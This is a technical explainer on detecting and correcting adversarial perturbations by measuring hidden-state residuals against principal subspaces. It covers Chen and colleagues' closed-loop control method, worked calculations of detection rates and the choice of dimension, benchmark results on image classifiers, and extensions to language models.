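The theorem behind this claim concerns correction. At each layer, a corrector adds a vector u to the hidden state to bring it closer to the target manifold. Chen and colleagues analyse a network of purely linear layers, x_{t+1} = θ_t(x_t + u_t), with a principal subspace at each layer. The correction minimizes

½‖Q(x + u)‖² + (c/2)‖u‖².

The first term measures the residual that remains after correction, and the second penalizes large corrections, with c setting the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Qx/(1 + c), so the corrected state is

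x + u = Px + aQx, where a = c/(1 + c).

The correction keeps the in-manifold part of the hidden state and multiplies the off-manifold part by a. It projects the state fully onto the subspace when c = 0 and leaves it almost unchanged when c is very large.

Now compare a perturbed input with its clean original. If the clean state lies exactly on the subspace, its residual is zero and the corrector leaves it alone. The difference e_t between the corrected state and the clean one then follows the rule

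e_{t+1} = θ_t(P_t + aQ_t)e_t.

Suppose every θ_t is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects. It then preserves lengths and right angles, and it maps the clean subspace at one layer onto the clean subspace at the next. In-manifold error stays in-manifold at full length, while off-manifold error shrinks by a factor of a at each layer. For an initial perturbation z, the squared error at layer t is therefore

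‖e_t‖² = a^(2t)‖Qz‖² + ‖Pz‖².

When c = 1, a = 0.5. For a perturbation of unit energy that is 90% off-manifold, the squared error is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.325 at t = 1 and about 0.114 at t = 3. More layers cannot reduce the error below 0.1, the energy of the in-manifold part.

If the layers are not orthogonal, the theorem gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. Suppose the first of three layers stretches one direction by 20% and everything else stays the same. With c = 1, the bound on the squared error at t = 3 is 1.56, although the error could not exceed 1.44 even without any correction. With c = 0.001, the value used in the group's later experiments, the bound falls to about 0.15. The proof also requires each layer to be invertible, so it does not cover layers that change the number of units.

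### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem bounds the error after correction, not the detection rate, and involves no threshold or false positive rate. A very short perturbation leaves a very small error but may be impossible to detect.

It also assumes that clean states lie exactly on the subspace. Chen and colleagues remark that their control becomes more effective as r decreases, because the in-manifold part of the perturbation vanishes as r approaches 0. But at r = 0 the subspace is a single point, and full projection would map every input, clean or perturbed, to the same state. The clean residuals are then as large as they can be, so the assumption fails.

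Dropping the assumption adds a term to the error. After one correction, the average squared distance from the original clean state is

‖Pz‖² + a²‖Qz‖² + (1 − a)²(λ_{r+1} + … + λ_d),

where the λ_i are the variances of the clean states along the discarded directions. With full projection (a = 0), discarding direction i removes an error of z_i² and adds one of λ_i. Lowering r therefore helps only while the perturbation's energy along a direction exceeds the clean variance there.

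### Calculating a detection rate

How well the residual detects a perturbation depends on a similar comparison between the perturbation and the clean variance. For example, a layer might have d = 512 units and clean states that follow a Gaussian distribution, with a variance of 0.5 along each of 32 directions and 0.001 along each of the other 480. If the builder picks r = 32, the principal subspace contains exactly the high-variance directions.

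The score of a clean state is the sum of its 480 squared discarded coordinates. For Gaussian states, this sum has

- mean Σλ_i = 480 × 0.001 = 0.48;
- standard deviation √(2Σλ_i²) = 0.001 × √960 = 0.031.

The score is a sum of many small terms, so it is approximately normally distributed. For clean states, its mean is 0.48 and its standard deviation is 0.031. About 5% of them therefore score above 0.48 + 1.645 × 0.031 = 0.531, so the builder sets the threshold there.

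A perturbation with off-manifold energy 0.1 raises the mean score to 0.58 and the standard deviation to 0.037. The new mean is 1.33 standard deviations above the threshold, so the detector catches about 91% of such perturbations. Each of the 480 discarded coordinates normally varies by about 0.03, and an evenly spread perturbation changes each one by only about 0.014. The detector works because it adds up hundreds of these small changes.

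If half the perturbation's energy lies in the 32 kept directions, only 0.05 remains to raise the score. The mean score is then 0.53, almost exactly at the threshold, and the detection rate falls to about 49%.

Making r too small weakens detection more. Suppose the builder picks r = 31, which discards one direction with a variance of 0.5. The standard deviation of the clean score rises from 0.031 to 0.71, and the threshold has to rise to about 2.4 to keep the false positive rate at 5%. A perturbation that adds 0.1 to the score now triggers the detector about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a clean input does.

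Dividing each squared coordinate by its variance prevents this collapse, because the badly placed direction then counts for no more than any other. The detection rate returns to 91%, and it is still about 90% at r = 0, where the variance-weighted residual becomes the Mahalanobis distance over all 512 directions. This fits the ResNet results of Kamoi and Kobayashi, in which leaving out the nine leading components made little difference to a variance-weighted score. The choice of r matters much more for the plain residual.

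### Choosing r

If r is too large, the subspace absorbs part of the perturbation. For a random perturbation, the expected off-manifold share is (d − r)/d. Chen and colleagues write that random perturbations have in-manifold and off-manifold parts of similar size, but this is true only when r is about half of d.

Discarding more of the 480 low-variance directions makes detection easier, because the noise in the clean score grows with the square root of the number discarded, while the energy of a random perturbation in those directions grows in proportion to the number. A lower-dimensional target manifold therefore helps until the projection starts to discard directions in which clean states vary widely.

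The usual rule keeps a fixed share of the variance, which can put the dimension above or below this point. The table shows three versions of the rule on the same layer, for random perturbations with a total energy of 0.1 and a 5% false positive rate.

| Variance to retain | r | Directions discarded | Off-manifold energy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 482 | 0.094 | 5% |
| 95% | 32 | 480 | 0.094 | 88% |
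| 99% | 348 | 164 | 0.032 | 54% |

The 480 weak directions together hold 2.9% of the total variance, so the 99% rule has to keep 316 of them. The 90% rule keeps two directions too few. The normal approximation overstates some of these rates by up to three percentage points, which does not affect the comparison. Chen and colleagues' paper gives a truncation error of 1% in the main text but 10% in the appendix formula. On this layer, these would give r = 348 and r = 30, respectively.

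Real eigenvalues usually fall off gradually, so choosing the best r requires testing. *Anomaly Detection on Financial Time Series* (2022) describes the same trade-off for market data. A model with too few components loses information about normal series and raises false alarms, while one with too many begins to reproduce noise and misses anomalies. The paper tests 5 to 200 components in steps of five and finds that detection becomes much harder once the model explains a high share of the variance.

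*AEGIS* (2026) ran a similar sweep on the movements of liquid-handling laboratory robots. It measured the F1 score on held-out data, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. F1 rose as the number of components increased to 15, which retained 97.7% of the variance in the normal data, and then levelled off. Between 15 and 25 components, the detection threshold shrank by about twelve orders of magnitude. The training set had only 26 trajectories, and 26 points span at most 25 dimensions around their mean, so a subspace with 25 components can reproduce them all exactly.

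The same limit can apply to a hidden layer. Chen and colleagues collected the states of 5,000 clean images. In a layer with more than 5,000 units, PCA on that many states finds no variance beyond the 4,999th direction. If new clean images vary in the remaining directions, a threshold set from the fitting data would be far too low.

Statistical rules that pick the number of components automatically may not help. *Automatic dimensionality selection for principal component analysis models with the ignorance score* (2019) reports that all the methods it tried on a laboratory dataset chose far more components than expected, probably because the measurement noise differed between directions. PCA is optimal only when noise is equal in all directions, and removing the noisiest variables improved the results. The units of a hidden layer need not be equally noisy either, so an automatic rule could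 also set r too high for them.

Sometimes no value of r works well, because the clean states do not lie near any low-dimensional flat surface. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the plain PCA residual poorly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The features have a nonlinear structure. The two groups' feature vectors also differ in length, so subtracting the mean of the familiar features shifts the unfamiliar ones in a misleading way.

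Fang and colleagues therefore scale every state to length 1, apply a nonlinear map based on the distances between states, and run PCA on the result. An exact computation would need a table comparing every training image with every other, which for ImageNet means about 1.6 trillion entries, so they approximate the map with random features or a small set of landmark states. The residual in the mapped space separates the two groups much better than the residual in the original space. Fang and colleagues did not design the method for adversarial perturbations, which may leave the length of a state almost unchanged.

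### Curved manifolds and nonlinear layers

Chen and colleagues extended the error theorem in 2022 to nonlinear layers and curved manifolds. For a perturbation of size ε, the error bound has two terms. The first grows in proportion to ε and is essentially the linear bound, applied to the flat approximation of each layer and manifold around the clean state. The second is of order ε² and grows with the curvature of the manifolds and the nonlinearity of the layers.

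The ε² term appears because a curved surface bends away from its tangent plane. On a circle of radius R, a step of length ε along the tangent ends about ε²/(2R) outside the circle. Halving the step divides this gap by four, and halving the radius doubles it.

The theorem applies only when ε is small enough, and the maximum allowed ε shrinks as curvature increases. Each layer's contribution to the ε² term is multiplied by a factor for every later layer, so the term can grow exponentially with depth. The proof requires layers with continuous second derivatives, which ReLU units lack at zero. The extension therefore explains why the linear analysis should hold for small perturbations, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a deep network.

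Curvature helps a detector in one small way. A long step along the tangent leaves a residual because the manifold curves away from it, even though the step is in-manifold at the start. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a tangent step of 0.5 scores about 0.014.

### The margin result

The 2022 paper also compares two margins of a classifier. The Euclidean margin is the length of the shortest perturbation in any direction that changes the label. The manifold margin is the length of the shortest one that stays on the manifold. For a linear classifier whose decision boundary points in a random direction, and data in a subspace with r dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove that

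average of (Euclidean margin / manifold margin) ≤ √(r/d).

To see why, let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest route from a clean state to the boundary runs along n. An attacker restricted to the subspace can only use the component Pn, so must travel 1/‖Pn‖ times as far. The ratio of the unrestricted margin to the restricted one is therefore ‖Pn‖. For a random direction n, the average of ‖Pn‖² is r/d. The average of ‖Pn‖ is then at most √(r/d), because an average can't exceed the square root of the average square.

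With r = 32 and d = 512 the bound is one quarter, so attacks that can leave the subspace are on average at most a quarter as long as attacks confined to it. Real boundaries are not random, but the bound is roughly the right size for images. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks had to be 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unconstrained ones, on datasets where √(d/r) ranges from 4.9 to 7.

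Chen and colleagues use this result to argue for correction, because projecting every state onto the subspace before classifying it replaces the Euclidean margin with the larger manifold margin. A small r/d helps detection by making the shortest attack almost entirely off-manifold, but it also makes that attack short, which is a drawback for detection.

Suppose the manifold margin is 2 in the 512-unit layer. The shortest attack has an average energy of about 4 × 32/512 = 0.25, of which 0.234 is off-manifold, and the detector almost always catches it. Now suppose the layer has 4,096 units, with r still 32 and the margin still 2, and the clean states also have a variance of 0.001 along each new direction. The off-manifold share of the attack rises from 94% to 99%, but its off-manifold energy falls to 0.031. The standard deviation of the clean score rises to 0.090, and the detection rate drops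 to about 10%.

### What a larger dimension gap does for the attacker

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) study this effect in trained networks. The gap, or codimension, is the ambient dimension minus the data's intrinsic dimension. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on data that form several low-dimensional clusters.

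Within each cluster, the data hardly vary in the off-manifold directions, so the network's weights along those directions contribute nearly the same amount for every clean input. Because these weights don't harm accuracy on clean data, training on that data does not push them toward zero. But an attacker can use them to change the output by moving an input off the manifold.

Haldar and colleagues prove upper bounds on the perturbation size needed for a successful attack. As the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows, the bound for off-manifold attacks goes to zero in L-infinity norm. The L2 bound also decreases, but levels off at a constant that depends on the intrinsic dimension. The bounds differ because an attacker can spread a perturbation with the same L2 norm over more coordinates, changing each one less.

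A larger gap therefore helps both the attacker and the detector, because it leaves more directions for off-manifold attacks, which are the attacks the residual can detect. The levelling-off in L2 norm also helps the detector, whose score is a squared L2 length. It suggests that the attacks' energy need not vanish as it does with a random boundary, although an upper bound on the smallest attack does not rule out smaller ones.

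Two of their experiments varied the gap in real images. In the first, they added a grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 without adding any information. As the border grew, the L2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank until it levelled off as the theory predicts. Yet the border would also have made an oblivious attacker easier to catch, because it is the same grey in every clean image and a detector could check it for changes.

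In the second experiment, they trained classifiers to separate dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels square. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed with resolution, but the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks as resolution increased. Part of the increase in vulnerability comes from the choice of norm, because with the same limit per value, an attacker can make the perturbation's L2 norm five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64, and its energy 25 times as large. The larger perturbation would also give a detector on the input a stronger signal.

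Extra dimensions help the detector when clean data barely vary in them, as in the grey border, because even a tiny change is then easy to spot, but they can help the attacker when each one adds its own noise, as in the layer of 4,096 units, because the noise can hide the perturbation.

Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension with three methods, which gave 38, 13 and 15 for MNIST, and 9, 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10. The methods rank the two datasets differently, but every estimate is far below the ambient dimension, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

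In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the dimension of the set of images a network assigns to a class with that of natural images of one class. They adjusted random noise until the classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated the dimension of the resulting set of images using the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which counts the directions that hold a substantial share of the variance. The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network on CIFAR-10 and about 10 for natural images of one class.

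The network confidently assigns images from almost the whole input space to a class, although real members of the class occupy a very small part of that space. A residual detector can reject many of the wrongly accepted images, provided that they still differ from real members at the layer it monitors. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the region of confidently accepted images had fewer dimensions.

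Robust training may reduce the residual's advantage. Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training surrounds the data with examples in every direction, which closes the gap and leaves no off-manifold attacks. Salvatore and colleagues find that the gap narrows but remains wide even in the most robust networks, so perturbations should still leave some residual in those networks.

### Checking the conditions on held-out data

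A builder can test whether a low-dimensional manifold helps detection at a given layer, using clean images held out from the fitting and attacked copies of them. Whether it helps depends on five conditions.

1. **Clean states lie close to the manifold.** The builder compares the scores of held-out states with those of the fitting states. If the held-out scores are much higher, the fit needs more data or a smaller r. The builder also computes λ_i²/Σλ_i² for each discarded direction, using held-out variances. A direction with a large share dominates the noise in the score, so the builder should keep it or divide by the variance.

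2. **Perturbations are mostly off-manifold at this layer.** Subtracting the clean state from the attacked one gives z, and ‖Qz‖²/‖z‖² is its off-manifold share. The baseline for a random perturbation is 1 − r/d. A much lower share means that the attack follows the manifold, and the builder should try another layer or a score that also measures position along the manifold.

3. **The off-manifold part is large enough.** If ‖Qz‖² is about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the clean scores, the plain residual catches about half the attacks at a 5% false positive rate. This rule assumes roughly normal scores, so the builder should also count detections directly. The test should include an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner.

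4. **The discarded directions hold little information about the label.** To check this, the builder replaces clean states with their projections and measures how much accuracy the network loses. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely but overlaps between the two groups, so a classifier also needs to know whether the animal has a beak, a feature with low variance. Suppose birds lie at 0.03 and insects at −0.03 along a discarded direction. An attack that moves a state from one value to the other can change the label, but the squared coordinate is 0.0009 both before and after, so the score stays the same. Dividing by the variance would not reveal the change either.

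5. **The choice of r carries over to new attacks.** If the builder picks r by its detection rate, the detector no longer depends on clean data alone. The builder should choose r on one set of images and attacks, then measure the detection rate on other images and an attack that played no part in the choice. Retraining the network changes its hidden states, so it requires a new fit and a new test.

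## Using the residual to correct the hidden state

A detector can reject an input with a large residual, but the residual also gives the direction back to the target manifold. Chen and colleagues use this direction to correct the hidden state while the network runs, so the network can still return a label. They leave the weights unchanged and, as in the error theorem, add a correction u_t at each layer, giving x_{t+1} = f(x_t + u_t). They call u_t the control and their method closed-loop control, an engineering term for adjusting a system according to measurements of its own state.

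### What the controls minimize

For each input, the solver looks for the controls that minimize

J = Σ_t [ ½‖r_t(x_t + u_t)‖² + (c/2)‖u_t‖² ],

where r_t(x) = x − E_t(x) is the residual at layer t. This is the cost from the error theorem, summed over the layers and extended to curved manifolds. In engineering, a controller usually steers a system along a known reference path and pays a final cost for missing its target. A network in use has no clean copy of the input to serve as a reference and no true label to serve as a target. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the reference path with the target manifolds and set the final cost to zero.

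The controls have to be chosen together, because a change at one layer alters every later state. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and its first layer maps (a, b) to (a, 2b). Clean inputs have b close to 0, but the projection at the input keeps both directions, so the residual there is always zero. At the next layer, the target manifold is the first axis. If an attacker changes the clean input (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the next state is (1, 1), whose residual has length 1.

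With c = 1, a corrector that handles one layer at a time does nothing at the input and halves the residual at the next layer, leaving 1/2. Minimizing J over both layers changes the second coordinate by −1/3 at the input and by −1/6 at the next layer, leaving 1/6. Most of the correction happens at the input, even though the residual there was zero, because a change there has twice the effect of the same change at the next layer.

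### The solver

Dynamic programming would solve the problem exactly by finding the best control for every possible state, but this is infeasible when a state has thousands of coordinates. Chen and colleagues instead use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best controls for a given input must satisfy. The solver starts with all controls at zero and repeats three steps.

1. **Forward pass.** It runs the network with the current controls and records the state and residual at each layer.
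2. **Backward pass.** Starting from p_T = 0, it computes p_t = A_tᵀp_{t+1} − g_t for each layer in reverse order. A_t is the layer's Jacobian, and g_t is the gradient of the layer's residual term. The vector p_t gives the direction in which a small change to x_t would most reduce the cost of this layer and all later ones.
3. **Update.** It replaces u_t with u_t + η(p_t − c u_t), where η is the step size.

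In the two-layer example, the second coordinate of p is −1 at the second layer and 2 × (−1) = −2 at the input. With η = 0.1, the first update sets the corresponding controls to −0.1 and −0.2, which cuts the residual from 1 to 0.5. The procedure amounts to gradient descent by backpropagation, but it updates the controls instead of the weights.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues published a faster solver. It starts from the greedy solution u_t = E_t(x_t) − x_t, which moves each state straight to its manifold. During the backward pass, it updates the control at each layer ten times before moving to the layer below. Three rounds of forward and backward passes are then enough. Each update still requires running and differentiating one layer, so the solver saves time only if it needs fewer updates in total.

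In the simplest case, the manifold is a principal subspace, c is zero, and the corrector handles one layer at a time. The correction then replaces each state with its projection, without iteration.

### How strong the correction should be

According to the error theorem, a smaller c is always better. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that a penalty reduces the damage done by an inaccurate manifold, and they list the penalty's role as an open question.

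Accounting for the clean residuals, which the theorem leaves out, suggests how to choose c. The part of the corrected error that depends on c is a²E + (1 − a)²Λ, where a = c/(1 + c) as before, E is the off-manifold energy of the perturbation and Λ is the average squared residual of clean states. This part is smallest when c = Λ/E, so the best correction gets stronger as E grows relative to Λ.

In the 512-unit layer from the previous section, Λ is 0.48. For a perturbation with E = 0.1, the best c is 4.8, which removes only about 17% of the residual. The residual detector catches 91% of such attacks, but full projection would put the state further from its clean original than the attack did, with an average squared error of 0.48 instead of 0.1. The network may still predict the correct label after full projection if the discarded directions hold little information about it.

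### Cost at inference

Projecting onto a principal subspace takes little computation. With 4,096 units and r = 100, the projection takes about 820,000 multiplications, while a fully connected layer from 4,096 units to 4,096 takes nearly 17 million.

The full solver takes far more computation, because one iteration for an input takes about as much as one training step on it. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 iterations and kept the number that performed best. They presumably judged this partly on attacked images, since correction lowered accuracy on clean ones. If so, a builder with only clean data could not choose the number this way.

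Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, rebuilt the linear version with five iterations. Each prediction required five forward and four backward passes and took 59 times as long as with the plain network. Even if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the passes explain only a 13-fold increase. The rest must come from other work, such as the projections, or from the implementation.

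### Results on a small network

In the 2021 experiments, Chen and colleagues fitted manifolds at the input and at four points inside a 20-layer ResNet with ordinary training. The linear version uses principal subspaces, and the nonlinear version uses small autoencoders everywhere except at the last point. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbation sizes as L-infinity limits in brightness levels out of 255.

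| Images | Uncorrected | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| FGSM, size 2 | 21% | 56% | 56% |
| FGSM, size 8 | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| PGD, size 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| PGD, size 4 | 0% | 31% | 19% |
| PGD, size 8 | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, size 2 | 8% | 75% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, size 8 | 0% | 76% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues used only oblivious attacks, generating adversarial images against the plain network and then giving them to the corrected one. Even so, correction fails against PGD with perturbations of size 8, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack hardly depends on the limit, probably because that attack minimizes the size of the perturbation instead of using all that the limit allows.

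On CIFAR-100, the linear version lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 60%. It raised accuracy from 0% to 17% under PGD at size 2, and from 0% to 47% under Carlini-Wagner at size 8. Croce and colleagues independently tested the method on CIFAR-10 and measured 89.1% accuracy on clean images and 34.5% under oblivious PGD at size 2, where the original paper reported 50%. They had to train their own network and search for some undocumented settings, which may explain part of the gap.

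### Correcting every layer or only the input

To test whether correcting the hidden layers helps, Chen and colleagues compared their method with projecting only the input onto its principal subspace. Under PGD, correcting every layer gave accuracies 43, 35 and 25 percentage points higher at perturbation sizes 2, 4 and 8. These gains can't all be for the network in the table, because a 25-point gain can't result in an accuracy of 11%. The FGSM gains of 27, 20 and 13 points are consistent with the table, and imply that projecting only the input gave accuracies of 29%, 20% and 7%, little better than no correction.

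A second comparison computed projections at every layer, one layer at a time. Under PGD at size 2, this method reached 4% accuracy, while the joint solution reached 50%. Under Carlini-Wagner at size 8, the figures were 49% and 76%. So most of the gain under PGD came from choosing the controls jointly, as in the two-layer example, rather than from measuring residuals at more layers. But the layer-by-layer method kept clean accuracy at 92%, which suggests that its corrections were gentler, so the two methods may also have differed in how strongly they corrected the hidden states.

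Correcting only the input can also work if the correction is good enough. Chen and colleagues cite PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones. It raised the accuracy of a 62-layer ResNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 78%, about the same as Chen and colleagues' own result on a different network.

### Results on larger networks

The 2022 experiments tested five larger networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, again assuming an oblivious attacker. For the ResNet-18 in the earlier comparison of embedding functions, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 0% to about 64% with learned manifolds and 60% with principal subspaces. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points with the manifolds and 8 with the subspaces. All five networks used the same set of learned embedding functions, and their accuracy under L-infinity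 attacks ranged from 63.89% to 75.39%.

They also tested three EfficientNets on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows accuracy for the smallest, EfficientNet-b0.

| Images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.68% | 59.92% |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity (4/255) | 0.21% | 46.08% |
| AutoAttack, L2 (0.8) | 1.73% | 49.86% |
| AutoAttack, L1 (10) | 5.86% | 50.4% |

The other two EfficientNets reached about 44% under L-infinity attacks.

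The linear corrector reached 60% under AutoAttack here, compared with 11% under PGD at the same limit in 2021. The networks and solvers differ, but the change of attack may also have made the task easier. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack does not increase the network's confidence in the wrong label after the network misclassifies an image. PGD continues to increase the loss until it runs out of steps. Many AutoAttack images may therefore lie just across the class boundary, where a modest correction can bring them back.

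The rise in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet can't come from removing perturbations. The embedding functions were trained with labels, so they probably add some information about the class. Some of the accuracy under attack may also come from this information, in which case it isn't purely evidence about distance from a manifold.

### Why adversarially trained networks gain less

In 2021, Chen and colleagues also corrected a ResNet-20 trained on PGD images. Under PGD at size 8, the linear version raised the network's accuracy from 40% to 46%. Accuracy fell from 74% to 73% at size 2 and from 83% to 80% on clean images.

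They argue that adversarial training already brings the states of perturbed images close to the clean subspace, which leaves little residual to remove. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' prediction that adversarial training gives perturbations a larger component within the manifold. A simpler explanation is that the network already classifies 74% of attacked images correctly, so it has less room to improve.

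Adversarial training helps only against attacks similar to those used in training. A ResNet-20 trained on FGSM images had 1% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of size 2, and correcting the hidden state raised this to 60%. Under Carlini-Wagner at size 8, the correction raised accuracy from 0% to 81%.

The 2022 gains on adversarially trained networks look larger. For a ResNet-18, the learned version raised accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack from 48.72% to 66.61%, and clean accuracy from 82.39% to 87.51%. The linear version reached 53.06% under attack and lowered clean accuracy to 81.0%. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack by default returns the original image if the attack fails or the network already mislabels the image. If Chen and colleagues used this default, only about 34% of the test images (82.39% minus 48.72%) were perturbed, and part of the 18-point gain comes from clean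 images that the original network had mislabelled.

### An attack along the manifold

Chen and colleagues found that correction restored much of the accuracy lost to an attack that stays on the manifold, which they call manifold-based. The error theorem suggests that correction should fail against such an attack, because the in-manifold part of a perturbation keeps its full length. The attack searches the codes of a generative model for an image that fools the classifier, so its images avoid the errors that earlier manifold-based defences looked for. At size 8, it reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 to 1%. The linear corrector raised this to 78% and the nonlinear one to 81%.

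Chen and colleagues explain that neither the attacker nor the defender has the exact manifold. An image can have no residual at the input and still differ slightly from real images, and later layers can amplify the difference. In the two-layer example, the perturbation (0, 0.5) leaves no residual at the input but produces a residual of length 1 at the next layer.

The paper measures how much the off-manifold part of the state differed between attacked images and their clean originals. The differences at the five points, from the input onwards, were 0, 0.016, 0.044, 0.011 and 0.055. The paper describes these differences as growing, although the fourth is smaller than the third. We can't tell from them whether a detector would flag the attack without knowing the size of the clean residuals at each point.

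The accuracies are further evidence that the signal comes from the hidden layers. At size 8, projecting every layer separately reached 64%, while projecting the input alone reached only about 12%, as implied by the full method's 66-point lead over it.

The result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the subspaces are exact and that each layer maps one onto the next. If an image lies exactly on the clean manifold, its later states lie on the clean manifolds of their layers, and a perfect corrector does not change them. The realistic but mislabelled characters that Stutz and colleagues found come close to this case. The experiment shows that correction can stop an attack along an approximate manifold, but correction gives no protection against true generalization errors.

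### From corrected labels to detection rates

The accuracies are indirect evidence about the residual. If reducing the residual restores the right label for half the images under PGD at size 2, the off-manifold part of the perturbation must have contributed to many of the errors. But the experiments had no detection threshold, and their results include no true or false positive rates. The drop in clean accuracy from 92% to 88% isn't a false positive rate, since a corrector can alter every clean state without changing most of the labels.

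The figures do limit how often a different detector, one that flags an input when correction changes its label, would flag attacked and clean images. For the ResNet-18 with ordinary training, every attacked image had the wrong label before correction and 63.89% had the right one afterwards, so this detector would flag at least 63.89% of them. On clean images, the network was wrong 5.29% of the time before correction and 7.19% afterwards, so the detector would flag between 1.9% and 12.5% of them. That range is too wide to judge whether the detector would be useful, and it doesn't show how well a threshold on the residual would work.

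Detection and correction also differ in which attacks are hard. Carlini-Wagner is often among the hardest attacks to detect, yet it was the easiest of the three standard attacks to correct. A corrector can shrink a residual of any size, including one that a detector would miss because it doesn't stand out from the variation among clean states.

Suppose a perturbation in the 512-unit layer has a total energy of 0.01, with 90% of it off-manifold. The residual detector catches it only about 9% of the time, while full projection removes the off-manifold part and leaves an in-manifold part of length 0.03. If the perturbation were ten times as long, the detector would almost always catch it, but the in-manifold part left after projection would have length 0.3, which might be enough to keep the wrong label. A system could therefore reject inputs with very large residuals and correct the rest.

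### Correcting only suspicious inputs

Some later methods use a detector to decide which inputs to correct, so most clean inputs avoid the loss of accuracy and the extra computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for CLIP in *Backdoor as Probe*. They compute the average shift that PGD causes in one layer's states over 1,000 ImageNet images, and keep only the part in the 256 directions where clean states have the least energy. They then edit the layer's weights so that a state with a large component along this part produces a strong response in a chosen output direction. They treat an input as suspicious if its response exceeds a threshold.

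Wang and colleagues correct suspicious inputs by changing the image rather than the hidden state. Two steps move the image's representation away from its current position, and a third mainly reduces the squared residual outside the clean principal subspace. Over 16 datasets, average accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, with little effect on clean accuracy. The method ran up to 5.7 times faster than comparable defences. However, the attacks were small, limited to 1/255, while the corrector could change each value by up to 4/255. Unlike a residual detector, their detector needs attacked images for setup.

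*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) corrects the features directly, using a small network trained on pairs of clean and perturbed features to map each perturbed one back to its clean counterpart. A second loss term penalizes changes to clean features. Training this network also requires examples of perturbations, but correcting a new input requires no search.

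Researchers have since applied closed-loop control to language models. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) computes the correction with a formula instead of an iterative search. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that a layer's Jacobian is similar for different inputs, so they can compute most of the controller in advance. They use the controller to steer hidden states towards chosen features, such as truthfulness, rather than towards a manifold of clean states.

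## Text, language models and vision-language models

An attacker can change an image by as little as they like, but can change text only in discrete steps, such as swapping one word for another. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. Swapping a word therefore replaces its vectors with others from the table, and the attacker can't choose values in between.

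Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured this jump on a classifier that labels the emotion in tweets. They compared an attack that replaces six words with a version of PGD that alters the token vectors directly, which no real attacker can do. The two attacks fooled the classifier about equally often (77% and 73% of the time), but word replacement moved the token vectors by an average L2 distance of 50.2, compared with 5.35 for PGD. Word replacement therefore has roughly ninety times the energy, and a residual detector should catch it more easily if a fair share of that energy is off-manifold.

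### Subspaces for a matrix of tokens

At each layer, a language model computes d numbers for each of the l tokens in a text, so the layer's hidden state is an l × d matrix X. Flattening this matrix into one vector makes PCA impractical because, with 100 tokens and d = 2,048, the vector has 204,800 coordinates and its covariance matrix has 42 billion entries.

*PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, which adapts the correction of hidden states to text, fits one subspace along the token axis and another along the feature axis. It stacks the states of N training texts that the model classifies correctly into an N × l × d block. It then applies a Tucker decomposition, which extends PCA to arrays with more than two axes. For each axis in turn, the method rearranges the block into an ordinary table, finds the principal directions and keeps enough of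 them to retain 99% of the variance. If V_L holds the token directions and V_D the feature directions, the projection of a state is

V_L V_Lᵀ X V_D V_Dᵀ,

and the residual is X minus this projection. If the subspaces keep r_L of the l token directions and r_D of the d feature directions, the expected in-manifold share of a random perturbation is (r_L/l)(r_D/d). Using both axes therefore leaves more of the perturbation in the residual than using the features alone.

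The method fits two further subspaces at each layer, one to the running sum of the states so far and one to the difference between the current state and the previous one. The difference can reveal a state that looks ordinary at its own layer but was reached by an unusual step. Writing Q, Q_S and Q_D for the projections that leave the residual of the state, the sum and the difference, the correction u_t minimizes

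½‖Q(x_t + u_t)‖² + ½‖Q_S(x_t + u_t + Σ_{s<t} x_s)‖² + ½‖Q_D(x_t + u_t − x_{t−1})‖² + (c/2)‖u_t‖².

A controller with these three terms is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The table lists the measured embedding dimensions for the first six layers of OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and d = 2,048. The last row gives the length of the combined residual for attacked texts.

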